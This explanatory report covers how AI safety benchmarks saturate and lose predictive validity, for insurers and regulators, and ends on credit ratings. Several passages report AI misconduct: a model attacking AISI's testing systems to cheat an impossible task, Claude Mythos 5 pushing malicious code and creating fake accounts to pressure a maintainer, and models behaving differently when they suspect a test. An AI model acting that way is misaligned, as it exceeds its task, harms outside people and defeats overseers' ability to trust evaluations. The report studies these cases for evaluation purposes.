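The high correlations mean the order of the benchmarks, from most to least saturated, hardly changes. But a retirement trigger depends on a benchmark's class, and only 11 of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same class when *a* went from 0.5 to 1. The researchers say most of the changes were to a neighbouring class, but the invented test would move by three classes.

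They chose 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the standard formula would make the largest ones look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. That matters less for a contract that names a single test. For one test with 1,000 unrelated items, a = 1 is probably the better starting point. A lower value makes sense if the items are mostly variants of the same few scams, because such items carry less information than their number suggests. Using the same settings as everyone else also has some merit, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) has already applied the defaults to seven more benchmarks, all of creative or other writing.

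A trigger should also name the leaderboard and the scorer, because leaderboards for the same benchmark can grade answers differently and many omit new models. A developer could fill several of the top five places with versions of one model, which would make scores across the market look closer than they are.

### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if the top systems are statistically alike and close to the ceiling. If the systems are alike but not close to the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. They may all be stuck on the same hard items, and a new kind of model could spread the scores out again. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example in slides presenting the study.

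The index tests only the first condition. It uses the best score so far as its estimate of the ceiling, so the leading system is at the ceiling by definition. By the index alone, LiveBench, a regularly updated general benchmark, looks more exhausted than MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. LiveBench has an S of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%, while MATH-500 has an S of 0.92 with top scores of 98% to 99%.

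An insurer would draw different conclusions from the two kinds of result. If five customer-service agents all refuse 79% of harmful requests, the test cannot rank them, but it does show that each complies with about one in five. A sensible insurer would charge more or decline the risk, and keep using the test. To avoid retiring a stagnated test, a trigger can also require, for example, that the best system score at least 95%.

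Even this can go wrong, because the highest achievable score may be below 100%. OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often failed on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had checks that rejected correct solutions. If a tenth of a test's items have such checks, a perfect system scores 90% and can never meet a 95% requirement. To find these faults, someone has to read the items that every system fails.

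### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues looked for benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear documentation and usable leaderboards, and added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers then recorded each benchmark's properties, including its age, size and format.

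With the default settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an S of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an S of at least 0.9. A higher value of a can only lower S, so the standard formula would give a smaller count. The "nearly half" figure therefore depends partly on the chosen settings.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated (54.5% of those more than five years old, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years), but the trend was not statistically significant. A joint analysis of all the properties found that age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The result for size is partly built into the formula for S, which includes n and so gives a longer test a lower S for the same two scores. The advice to write longer tests is still sound, because more items make a real gap easier to see.

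The study also found no difference in saturation between benchmarks with public test items and those with private ones, and the researchers conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate among private benchmarks could plausibly be from 7% to 93%. An insurer therefore cannot tell from this result whether a certifier's secret scenarios will stay useful longer than public ones.

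Only one of the 60 benchmarks, AIR-Bench, was built to measure safety. Its harmful requests are based on the risk categories in regulations and company policies. Two others are borderline. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and has a moderate S of 0.55. RewardBench tests the models that developers use to score answers during training, and some of its items concern harmful requests. The rest cover subjects such as mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. The study is good evidence that saturation is common in benchmarks of ability, but it doesn't show how common it is in safety tests.

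### When every system passes a behaviour test

A behaviour test that every system passes can still serve as a minimum standard, since an agent that suddenly scored 70% would stand out. A hospital could keep requiring 95% on version 1.0 from every bidder, but it would need another way to choose among the bidders.

The lost information can be worth a lot of money, because systems with similar scores near the ceiling can fail at very different rates. By December, the leading agents in the invented example score 98% or 99%. An agent at 98% fails twice as often as one at 99%. If each received 10,000 harmful requests a year, similar to those in the test, the first would comply with about 200 and the second with about 100.

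With 1,000 items, even the standard formula puts that gap at 1.8 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 researchers usually require to treat a difference as real. Telling 99.8% from 99.9% would take about 11,500 items. Using harder requests often takes less work, because it lowers scores to a range where the systems differ more. Anthropic (2026) added "new, higher-difficulty assessments" to the safeguard tests in its February system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

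### When models succeed at a rule-out test

A rule-out test can no longer provide reassurance about a model once that model succeeds, and the saturation index, S, may not reflect this. Suppose the best model completes 90% of a test's dangerous tasks and the fifth-best completes 40%. S would be close to 0 because the test separates the models well, but the test could no longer rule out danger from the best one. For a rule-out test, the trigger should be the first model to cross the threshold.

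The clearest documented case is in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. One danger the company tracks is that a model could do enough AI research to speed up the development of its successors. The threshold is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff or that roughly doubles the pace of progress. Earlier system cards used automated research tasks to rule this out.

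Mythos Preview passed the marks equivalent to four and eight hours of skilled human work on every task, and the 40-hour mark on two thirds of them. According to the card, the set of tasks "no longer provides evidence that capabilities are short of the thresholds of interest". Some of the tasks still show differences between models. In one, which asks a model to speed up a training program, the average speed-up rose from 17 times with Opus 4.5 to 34 with Opus 4.6 and 52 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic still reports those results to compare models, but does not use them to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

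It relied instead on several weaker kinds of evidence:

- **Daily use.** The main reason for its conclusion was that staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. The card gives examples of its mistakes, such as rerunning identical code about 160 times in search of a lucky measurement.
- **A staff survey.** One of 18 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.
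- **A capability trend.** The company combined hundreds of benchmarks into an index and looked for faster progress, since no acceleration at all would have ruled out acceleration caused by AI.
- **Outside testing.** In one unpublished research problem, the model rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6.

The trend did not establish whether Mythos Preview was below the threshold, because progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the analysts split the data. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to human research, based on interviews whose details it could not publish. Most of the index's benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which left a wide margin of error around the model's score. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model".

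Later system cards have continued with this approach. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a similar index in OpenAI's November card. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's card from the same month, Mowshowitz (2026) objects strongly to how the company handles this threshold. Such disputes are hard to resolve when the evidence is the judgement of the company's own staff.

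Outside evaluators have the same difficulty. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. Its September summary for Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, with a few tests of METR's own. Its November summary for Mythos 5.2 relied mainly on one research task and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and interview. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit the September and November summaries before METR approved them, so a regulator should not count them as fully independent evidence.

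Tests of hacking ability have stopped telling models apart even faster. Cybench consists of 40 challenges from security competitions. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical commentary, reports that Anthropic already gave a score of about 100% in its February card for Opus 4.6 and said there that current benchmarks could no longer track progress. In April, Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges that Anthropic ran, succeeding on all ten attempts at each. Anthropic turned to tests on real software, including one in which the model tries to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. Outside testers had Mythos Preview attack simulated networks. It was the first model to complete one that would take an expert more than ten hours, but it failed on another that imitated industrial control systems. A rule-out test needs failures like this one, although the testers noted that the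 model might have done better with a larger computing budget.

In biology, some tests could still rule out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic dropped the tests that an earlier model had saturated and kept trials with people. Twelve biologists used Mythos Preview to write a laboratory protocol for producing a virus, and their protocols contained an average of 4.3 errors serious enough to make the procedure fail. The company would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Trials like this are slow and expensive, and an average from twelve participants is imprecise.

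Developers can also assume that the danger is present instead of trying to rule it out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology, and describes safeguards to match. In September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in its highest category of cyber risk. The important tests are then those of how the safeguards behave, such as whether the model and its filters block a request for help with an attack. An insurer whose policy still requires a low score on a hacking test would be checking the model's capability when it needs to check the safeguards.

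None of the replacements fits easily into a contract. A clause can require a score below 20% on a named test, but it is hard to write a pass mark for a survey of 18 employees. This gives institutions a practical reason to keep citing the old test after the laboratory that runs it has stopped relying on it.

### When a saturated test means the problem is solved

Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a test is valid and measures a clearly defined ability, saturation may simply mean that models have mastered the task. A buyer should be pleased, for example, if every agent on the market refuses to write fraudulent emails. On a rule-out test, though, mastery is not reassuring, because the task is dangerous.

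Testing a system on new items of the same kind is the most direct way to tell whether a high score reflects mastery or a test that is no longer valid. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new flaws may have been harder, or the old ones may have appeared in the model's training data. Either way, the perfect score did not carry over to new flaws. A second score close to 100% would have made mastery the more likely explanation.

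For a refusal test, the next step is to try harmless requests, because a model can score 100% by refusing everything. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98% to 99% for safety but answered only 78% to 84% of harmless requests that looked risky. Models in that study that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (2026), which used questions about biological research, found a more extreme case in Kimi K2.6, which refused more often than any other model but was barely more likely to refuse dangerous questions than harmless ones. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and was better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

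A high overall score can also hide a weak area. Suppose an agent refuses 980 of 1,000 requests, and all 20 failures are among the 50 that concern pension fraud. Its overall score is 98%, but its score on pension fraud is 60%, which a pension provider would want to know before buying the agent.

If a behaviour test passes these checks, the problem it covers may well be solved for current systems. The institution can keep the test as a cheap minimum requirement, in case a later model gets worse, and focus on risks on which suppliers still differ. Akhtar and Reuel consider a saturated test that already had known flaws the worst case, because its high scores create false confidence that the problem is solved.

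## Checking whether scores still predict behaviour in use

A test can give systems widely different scores without predicting which will cause harm. Five customer-service agents might score 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% on a behaviour test. The saturation index would be close to zero, but the test would be useless to an insurer if the agent at 95% later led to as many claims as the agent at 60%. Checking for this requires comparing the scores with other evidence of how the systems behave.

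### What it costs when a test stops predicting

In a hypothetical group of 100 systems, 20 are unsafe. When the test was new, 16 of the unsafe systems and 8 of the safe ones failed it. A year later, only 2 of the unsafe systems and none of the safe ones fail.

| Situation | Unsafe systems that fail | Safe systems that fail | Passes | Unsafe systems among the passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test | 16 | 8 | 76 | 4 (5.3%) |
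| Same test a year later | 2 | 0 | 98 | 18 (18.4%) |
| No test | – | – | 100 | 20 (20%) |

An insurer that keeps the discount it set when the test was new will underestimate the risk of a passing system by a factor of about 3.5. Suppose an unsafe system costs $100,000 a year in claims and a safe one costs nothing. When the test is new, the insurer breaks even by charging about $5,300 for each system that passes. A year later, the same price brings in about $520,000 from 98 customers, while claims come to $1.8 million.

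Vendors would probably complain about the test less than before, because it no longer fails any safe systems. The pass rate would not reliably warn of a problem either. If the test failed 24 systems at random, 76 would pass, just as when it was new, but about 15 of those (20%) would be unsafe, the same share as with no test.

The remedy depends on why scores stopped predicting behaviour. New items may be enough to fix a contaminated test, but they will not make a test written for chatbots suitable for an agent that can move money.

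### Contamination

A model trained on a test's items can learn the right response to those items without learning the behaviour they represent. If the 1,000 requests in version 1.0 of the invented behaviour test are in the training data with refusals, an agent may refuse all of them and still write a fraudulent email when a customer words the request differently. On a rule-out test, however, memorising the answers usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so an insurer might charge too much.

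Tests with fixed, public items are the most at risk of becoming invalid. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 89% use a fixed dataset. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of the people who develop safety benchmarks, cites earlier research that found leaked items and saturation had made many public benchmarks invalid.

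The usual check is to write new items in the same way as the old ones and compare the scores. Suppose an agent refuses 98% of the original 1,000 requests but only 90% of 200 new ones. The gap is about 3.7 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the new requests might be harder. To find out, the tester can give both sets to a model whose training ended before the test came out. If that model scores 85% on the old requests and 84% on the new ones, the two sets are about equally hard, and contamination becomes the more likely explanation for the agent's drop. The same comparison would help explain GPT-6 Astra's much lower score on the rebuilt version of ExploitBench.

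Small gaps need more caution. With the same numbers of items, a drop from 98% to 95% would be 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Benchmark papers often skip this check. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 papers on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A developer, unlike an insurer, can also search its training data for the test items, but the search may miss paraphrased or translated items.

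### Training towards the test

A developer can raise a model's score without training on any of the test's items. It can find the kinds of request the model gets wrong, generate thousands of similar ones and train on those. This is ordinary good engineering if the model becomes safer in general, but the score becomes misleading if the model improves only on requests that look like the test.

New items written in the same way may not detect this, because the model was trained on that style. The tester has to keep the harm the same and change the form, for example by spreading a fraudulent request over five messages or hiding it in a document the agent has to summarise. Suppose an agent refuses 98% of the original requests, 97% of new ones in the same style and 80% of those spread over several messages. The 97% score makes contamination unlikely. The 80% score suggests that the training was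 too narrow, although the tester would again need to compare other models in case longer conversations are harder for all of them.

Another possible sign is a high refusal score combined with many refusals of harmless requests, as with the Qwen 3.5 models in *SSP-Bench*. This pattern could come from training that rewarded refusal too broadly or from a deliberate decision to be cautious.

The same difficulty affects tests of whether models act as their developers intend. Companies publish scores on these tests, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the tests. For the most part, only the developer knows what the models were trained on.

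Some models go further and cheat during the test itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally gave one model an impossible hacking task. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI built a monitor to count attempts to cheat, and treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some. Testers can check for cheating by including a few tasks they know are impossible, since a model can pass those only by cheating.

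### Evaluation awareness

Test scenarios often contain clues that they are tests, such as an implausible company name or a temptation that is too convenient. If a model picks up on these clues, its score reflects how it behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

The highest recent figure comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December. In the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developer intends.)

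The 96% figure counts the tests in which the model raised the possibility that it was being tested. It does not mean that the model was convinced, that the thought changed what it did, or that 96% of its results are wrong. The model may also have the same thought during ordinary work. If it had the thought in 90% of real conversations, the thought would barely help it tell tests from real use. If it had the thought in only 5%, it could probably tell the two apart well enough to behave differently. The 96% figure covers only tests, so it can't show which is the case.

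It does imply that the tests provide very little evidence about how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. At the same rate, a test of 1,000 scenarios would include only 40 in which the model did not consider the possibility. Even if it acted safely in all 40, its true rate of unsafe behaviour in such cases could plausibly be as high as 7%. Those 40 scenarios might also be unusual in other ways.

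Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. An investigator with access to the model's internal signals examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how large the effect is, or whether it makes the model behave better or worse.

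A model's belief that it is in a simulation can make its behaviour worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A company's agent could similarly mistake a live payment system for a simulated one.

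Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5, but this may not mean they are safer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of being tested.

A tester can measure how much recognising a test changes an agent's behaviour by running two versions of the same scenarios. One looks like a normal test, and the other is as close as possible to real use, perhaps rebuilt from a customer's past conversations. If the agent refuses 98% of harmful requests in the first version and 90% in the second, recognising the test could account for the difference, and an insurer should base its price on the 90%. Developers can also weaken the model's internal signals associated with tests and run the scenarios again. However, a model may still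 recognise the realistic version as a test, and changing its internal signals may affect other behaviour.

### What METR concluded from Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic concluded in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (acting against their developer's intentions) was low as of July. The company acknowledged that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

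METR published an outside review of that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

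METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic that the model is low-risk affects how long that conclusion will last. If a model is low-risk because it is not yet capable of serious damage, the conclusion may not apply to the next model, which may be more capable. An investor who read only that METR agreed would miss this.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and collected no evidence themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed parts, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, so they were free to criticise the evidence.

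METR had wider access to private data for a second review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. A regulation that takes effect at that threshold could therefore apply even if everyone agrees that the current danger is low.

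### Safety scores that track general ability

More capable models tend to do better on most tests, including some labelled as safety tests. A model with more knowledge and better reading comprehension will usually give better answers to questions about ethics or common misconceptions, so its safety score can rise from one release to the next even if the developer has done no work on safety.

*Safetywashing* (2024) made this problem widely known. It tested dozens of chat models on many safety benchmarks and checked whether the scores rose with general ability and the computing used in training. For many of the benchmarks, the correlation was high. The paper calls presenting such gains as progress on safety "safetywashing". It also points out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that produced random scores would have one too.

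*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied two checks from psychology to 56 benchmarks. Convergent validity is whether tests of the same quality agree with each other, and discriminant validity is whether a test stays distinct from tests of other qualities. The 2024 study mainly tested discriminant validity. Like that study, the 2026 paper found that some benchmarks, including safety benchmarks, fall short of the concepts they are meant to measure.

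Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the order of models in the middle of the ranking depends on the benchmark, so general ability cannot be the whole explanation. If every safety benchmark measured only general ability, they would all put models in roughly the same order. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines whether there is a single tendency to refuse harmful requests, and whether it alone determines the score on HarmBench, a widely used set of such requests. If refusing to help with a cyberattack and refusing to reproduce song lyrics are separate tendencies, the combined score is an average of different things, and two models with the same score could be risky in different ways.

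A buyer can make a rough check by plotting safety scores against a general ability index. Suppose agents A and B both score 94% on safety, but the trend across the market predicts 94% for A and 88% for B. B scores six points higher than its ability predicts, so its result is better evidence that its developer has done more work on safety.

An insurer may not care why an agent scores well. If more capable agents cause fewer losses, a score that tracks ability will still predict claims. But ability can also make failures worse. Yu and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is better than GPT-2 at almost everything but can also produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not. A score that tracks ability could therefore rise as the potential losses get larger.

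### A change in use

A test can stay uncontaminated and accurate but no longer match what the product does. A person can read a chatbot's text before acting on it, but an agent can send emails, change records and make payments itself, and each step may depend on the one before. Many tests do not cover agents' actions. In the same review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues found that 68% use single exchanges with the model, and 81% cover only risks that the test's designers had defined in advance.

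The AISI incident gives an idea of what such tests miss. The institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was normal for the institute's hacking tests at the time, but not the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. The conditions were too unusual to apply this rate to a customer-service agent. AISI (2026) found that the most serious case, an attack on a software project, caused no real harm.

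Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the situation in simulation and also asked the model directly about what it was doing. It frequently attacked even when it said, in answer to their questions, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A test that only asked questions would have recorded the right answer and missed the attack.

To check for a change in use, an institution can list how the tested system differs from the one in service:

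| Question | In the test | In use now |
|---|---|---|
| How long is a typical session? | One message | Forty steps over two hours |
| What can the system do? | Write text | Read accounts and issue refunds up to $500 |
| Whose text does it read? | The tester's | Customers' emails and attachments |
| Who checks the result? | A scoring model | Nobody, unless the customer complains |

In this invented case, every row is a reason for the hospital or insurer to doubt the old score. The next step is to test for the same kinds of harm with the tools switched on. If the agent refuses 98% of requests for fraudulent refunds in conversation but issues the refund 12% of the time when the request arrives in an email attachment, the insurer should use the 12% figure. The test needs a sealed copy of the payment system, because the AISI incident began with a test connected to the real internet.

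Some risks arise before a product reaches customers. Outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in this recommendation because it has been taking steps towards doing the work itself. Even so, a company that insures an AI developer against its own accidents should not rely on a test of the final product.

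### Turning a score into an expected loss

A benchmark measures how often a system fails on the test's requests. Losses also depend on how often customers make similar requests and how much each failure costs.

Yu and colleagues suggest first multiplying the share of requests that a model does not refuse by how often people make that kind of request in real conversations. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. Requests about self-harm made up about 0.05% of real queries, and requests for sexual content about 5.9%. By this formula, the model would give about 11 unsafe answers on self-harm per million queries and about 9,000 on sexual content. (The paper's own table gives a figure for sexual content that does not follow from its formula.) The less frequent failure may be more serious, so an insurer would also have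 to account for the cost of each kind of failure.

The paper goes on to estimate a yearly loss from copyright claims. It takes GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on HarmBench and imagines a medium-sized service with 3.6 million queries a year:

1. About 1% of queries are attempts to get around the model's safeguards, which gives 36,000 attempts.
2. The model fails on 0.6% of them, or 216 times.
3. About 0.2% of those failures lead to legal action, or 0.43 cases a year.
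4. Each case costs about $31,600, for an expected loss of about $14,000 a year.

The paper rounds this to $10,000 and presents it only as an order of magnitude. Several inputs are rough stand-ins. For example, step 1 counts all attempts to get around safeguards as if they concerned copyright. But the calculation turns a score into a prediction that the insurer can later compare with real claims.

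### Comparing scores with incidents and claims

The most direct check of predictive validity is whether systems with better scores later cause less harm. An insurer has to define an incident before it sees the results, so that nobody can choose a definition that makes the test look more accurate. It then matches each incident with the score, test version and system settings that applied at the time, and divides the number of incidents by the amount of use.

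In an invented example, an insurer groups its customers' agents by score:

| Score on the behaviour test | Conversations | Incidents | Incidents per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 98% | 4 million | 6 | 1.5 |
| Above 98% | 6 million | 3 | 0.5 |

The agents with lower scores had three times the rate of incidents, which is encouraging. But with only nine incidents, a difference this large in the expected direction would occur by chance about one time in ten if the test predicted nothing. The insurer should also check that the two groups do similar work. A company may give its best-scoring agent the riskiest jobs, such as approving loans, and that agent's higher losses would then make the test look worse than it is.

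An insurer that rejects every system that fails a safety evaluation never sees how those systems would have performed. It can compare the losses from systems that passed with its forecast, but it cannot show that the systems that failed would have done worse. To find out, it could insure a few of them with low coverage limits and higher premiums, or look at records from before it required the evaluation.

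Even a large loss of validity may not show up in a year of claims. In the earlier example, 18 of the insurer's 98 passing systems were unsafe. If each unsafe system has a 10% chance of a claim in a given year, the insurer should expect 1.8 claims, compared with about 0.5 if the test still worked as it did when new. But there is a 45% chance that it will get no more than one claim, which would not be surprising if the test still worked, so it could easily renew all 98 policies at the old price.

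Waiting for more data helps less than it would in car insurance, because the models change. At the pace of recent releases, a customer might run four or five versions in a year, so a claim in December may involve a model that did not exist when the insurer recorded the score in January. The insurer has too few claims to analyse each version separately, but combining them means assuming that the versions behave alike, which is part of what it wants to find out. With precise records, it can try both. Yu and colleagues advise testers to record the exact model, access date, settings, instructions and scorer, and an insurer could require the same details after an incident.

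Many incidents never get into the records. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which its models had reached real outside systems, and found three. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January, which the company discovered in August while preparing material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic had complete logs and a strong reason to look, and still overlooked an incident for months. A retailer that keeps its agent's logs for 30 days would have little chance of finding a similar one. Customers may also settle complaints privately, or blame an employee for the agent's error.

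Insurers can get more evidence from the same period by counting near misses as well as claims. The attack on the software project in AISI's test caused no loss, so it would not have appeared in claims data, but it revealed a serious weakness. Companies could also review a random sample of their agents' conversations, which would uncover failures that nobody reported. If several insurers pooled these records, they could test a score against many more incidents than any of them would see alone.

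Until that data exists, an insurer can set its price to reflect its uncertainty about the test. If it thinks the test is equally likely to be as accurate as when it was new or as inaccurate as it was a year later, it should assume that about 12% of passing systems are unsafe. It would then offer a smaller discount than the original one, but still charge less to cover a passing system than if there were no test.

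## Finding the rules that keep an outdated test in use

An institution may have to keep using a test after finding that it no longer predicts harm, because a law or contract gives the test a role that does not depend on its accuracy. A rule can name the test, give a legal privilege to anyone who passes, or protect them from blame if something goes wrong. Some rules do all three, so people may still have good reasons to use a test after its name is deleted from one document.

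### What to ask of each rule or contract

A document names a test if the author's withdrawal of that test would force someone to amend the document. The invented hospital tender would need amending because it requires 95% on version 1.0, but a contract that requires "up-to-date evaluation" would not. Some authorities have little choice about naming a version. US federal agencies, for example, generally cannot adopt future editions of a private standard in advance.

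A researcher can identify a privilege by asking what a company may do after passing the test that it could not do before. It might be able to sell to public hospitals, hold less capital or release a product without a licence. If the privilege is worth a lot, companies will pay for the test even if nobody believes the result. It therefore helps to ask whether they would still pay for the result without the privilege.

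One way to find rules that protect people from blame is to ask whether having passed the test would help the company, or the official who approved its product, if somebody got hurt. For example, a procurement officer may have to choose between an AI agent that passed the test named in the guidance and another that did better on a newer test the guidance does not mention. The officer can point to the guidance if the first agent causes harm, but has to defend a personal judgement if the second one does, and may therefore pick the first while privately thinking it less safe. This protection is easy to miss because it may come from a law other than the one that names the test.

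### Credit ratings as a regulatory licence

Credit rating agencies grade bonds and other debts by how likely the borrower is to repay. The highest grade is AAA, and grades of BBB- or higher count as "investment grade". Two agencies, Moody's and S&P, dominate the market.

US regulators first referred to credit ratings after the stock market crash of 1929, and the references multiplied from the mid-1970s. One rule applied to money market funds, where people and companies keep cash they may need at short notice. At least 97% of a fund's securities had to be rated in the top short-term category.

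The law professor Frank Partnoy has argued since 1999 that such rules turned ratings into a "regulatory licence". He writes in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) that even if a rating contains little or no information, it is valuable because it gives a borrower access to investors whom the rules restrict.

Suppose a company borrows $500 million by selling short-term notes. A top rating allows money market funds to buy the notes freely, and the extra demand lowers the company's interest rate by 0.1 percentage points, which saves it $500,000 a year. The company would gain by paying any annual fee below that amount for the rating, even if every fund manager thought the rating was uninformative. The rating agency could also issue inaccurate ratings without losing the company's business, as long as regulators accepted them.

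Thomas McGuire, an executive at Moody's, made much the same point in a 1995 speech. He said that when governments regulate with ratings, borrowers pay for "a license from a government" instead of for credibility with investors (quoted in Mollengarden, *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance*).

The older explanation is that rating agencies depend on their reputations. Investors cannot examine every borrower, so they trust an agency with a good record, and borrowers pay for its opinion because investors trust it. If so, demand for an agency's ratings should fall after a spectacular mistake, whereas if agencies are selling a licence, demand should hold up until the rules change.

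### The failure of ratings in 2007 and 2008

The agencies had given their highest rating, AAA, to many securities built from US home loans, including subprime loans, which went to people with poor credit histories. When house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, the agencies had to lower those ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. A Senate subcommittee found that more than 90% of the AAA ratings on subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 had fallen below investment grade, to "junk". The subcommittee thought the sudden mass downgrades, perhaps more than any other single event, had triggered the crisis.

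The rules made the mistake more damaging. An investor who only consults ratings can choose how to respond to a downgrade, but one allowed to hold a security only if it has a certain rating may have to sell. Many institutions followed similar rules, so they could all come under pressure to sell at the same time.

Demand for ratings survived the crisis, as Partnoy's account predicts. This doesn't prove the account, because investors who had lost faith in Moody's and S&P had few other agencies to turn to.

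### Section 939A and the search for a substitute

Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 939A required every federal agency to review its regulations, remove "any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings", and substitute whatever standard of creditworthiness the agency considered appropriate.

It was hard to find a substitute. De Pascalis (2016), in *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors’ over-reliance*, lists five qualities that people wanted from one in the debate that followed. It had to:

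- measure risk reliably for different kinds of debt
- work consistently and transparently across them
- adjust promptly when a borrower's risk changed
- adapt to new financial practices
- be simple enough for small banks to use.

Participants in the debate acknowledged that ratings already had these qualities. Regulators were in effect looking for something as convenient as a rating but without its faults.

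Each alternative had only some of these qualities. A bond's credit spread, the extra interest that investors demand for holding a risky bond, responds to news much faster than a rating does, but many bonds rarely trade and so have no reliable current price. A bank can analyse a borrower's finances itself, but two banks may reach different conclusions about the same bond, and a small credit union may not have the staff to do this analysis.

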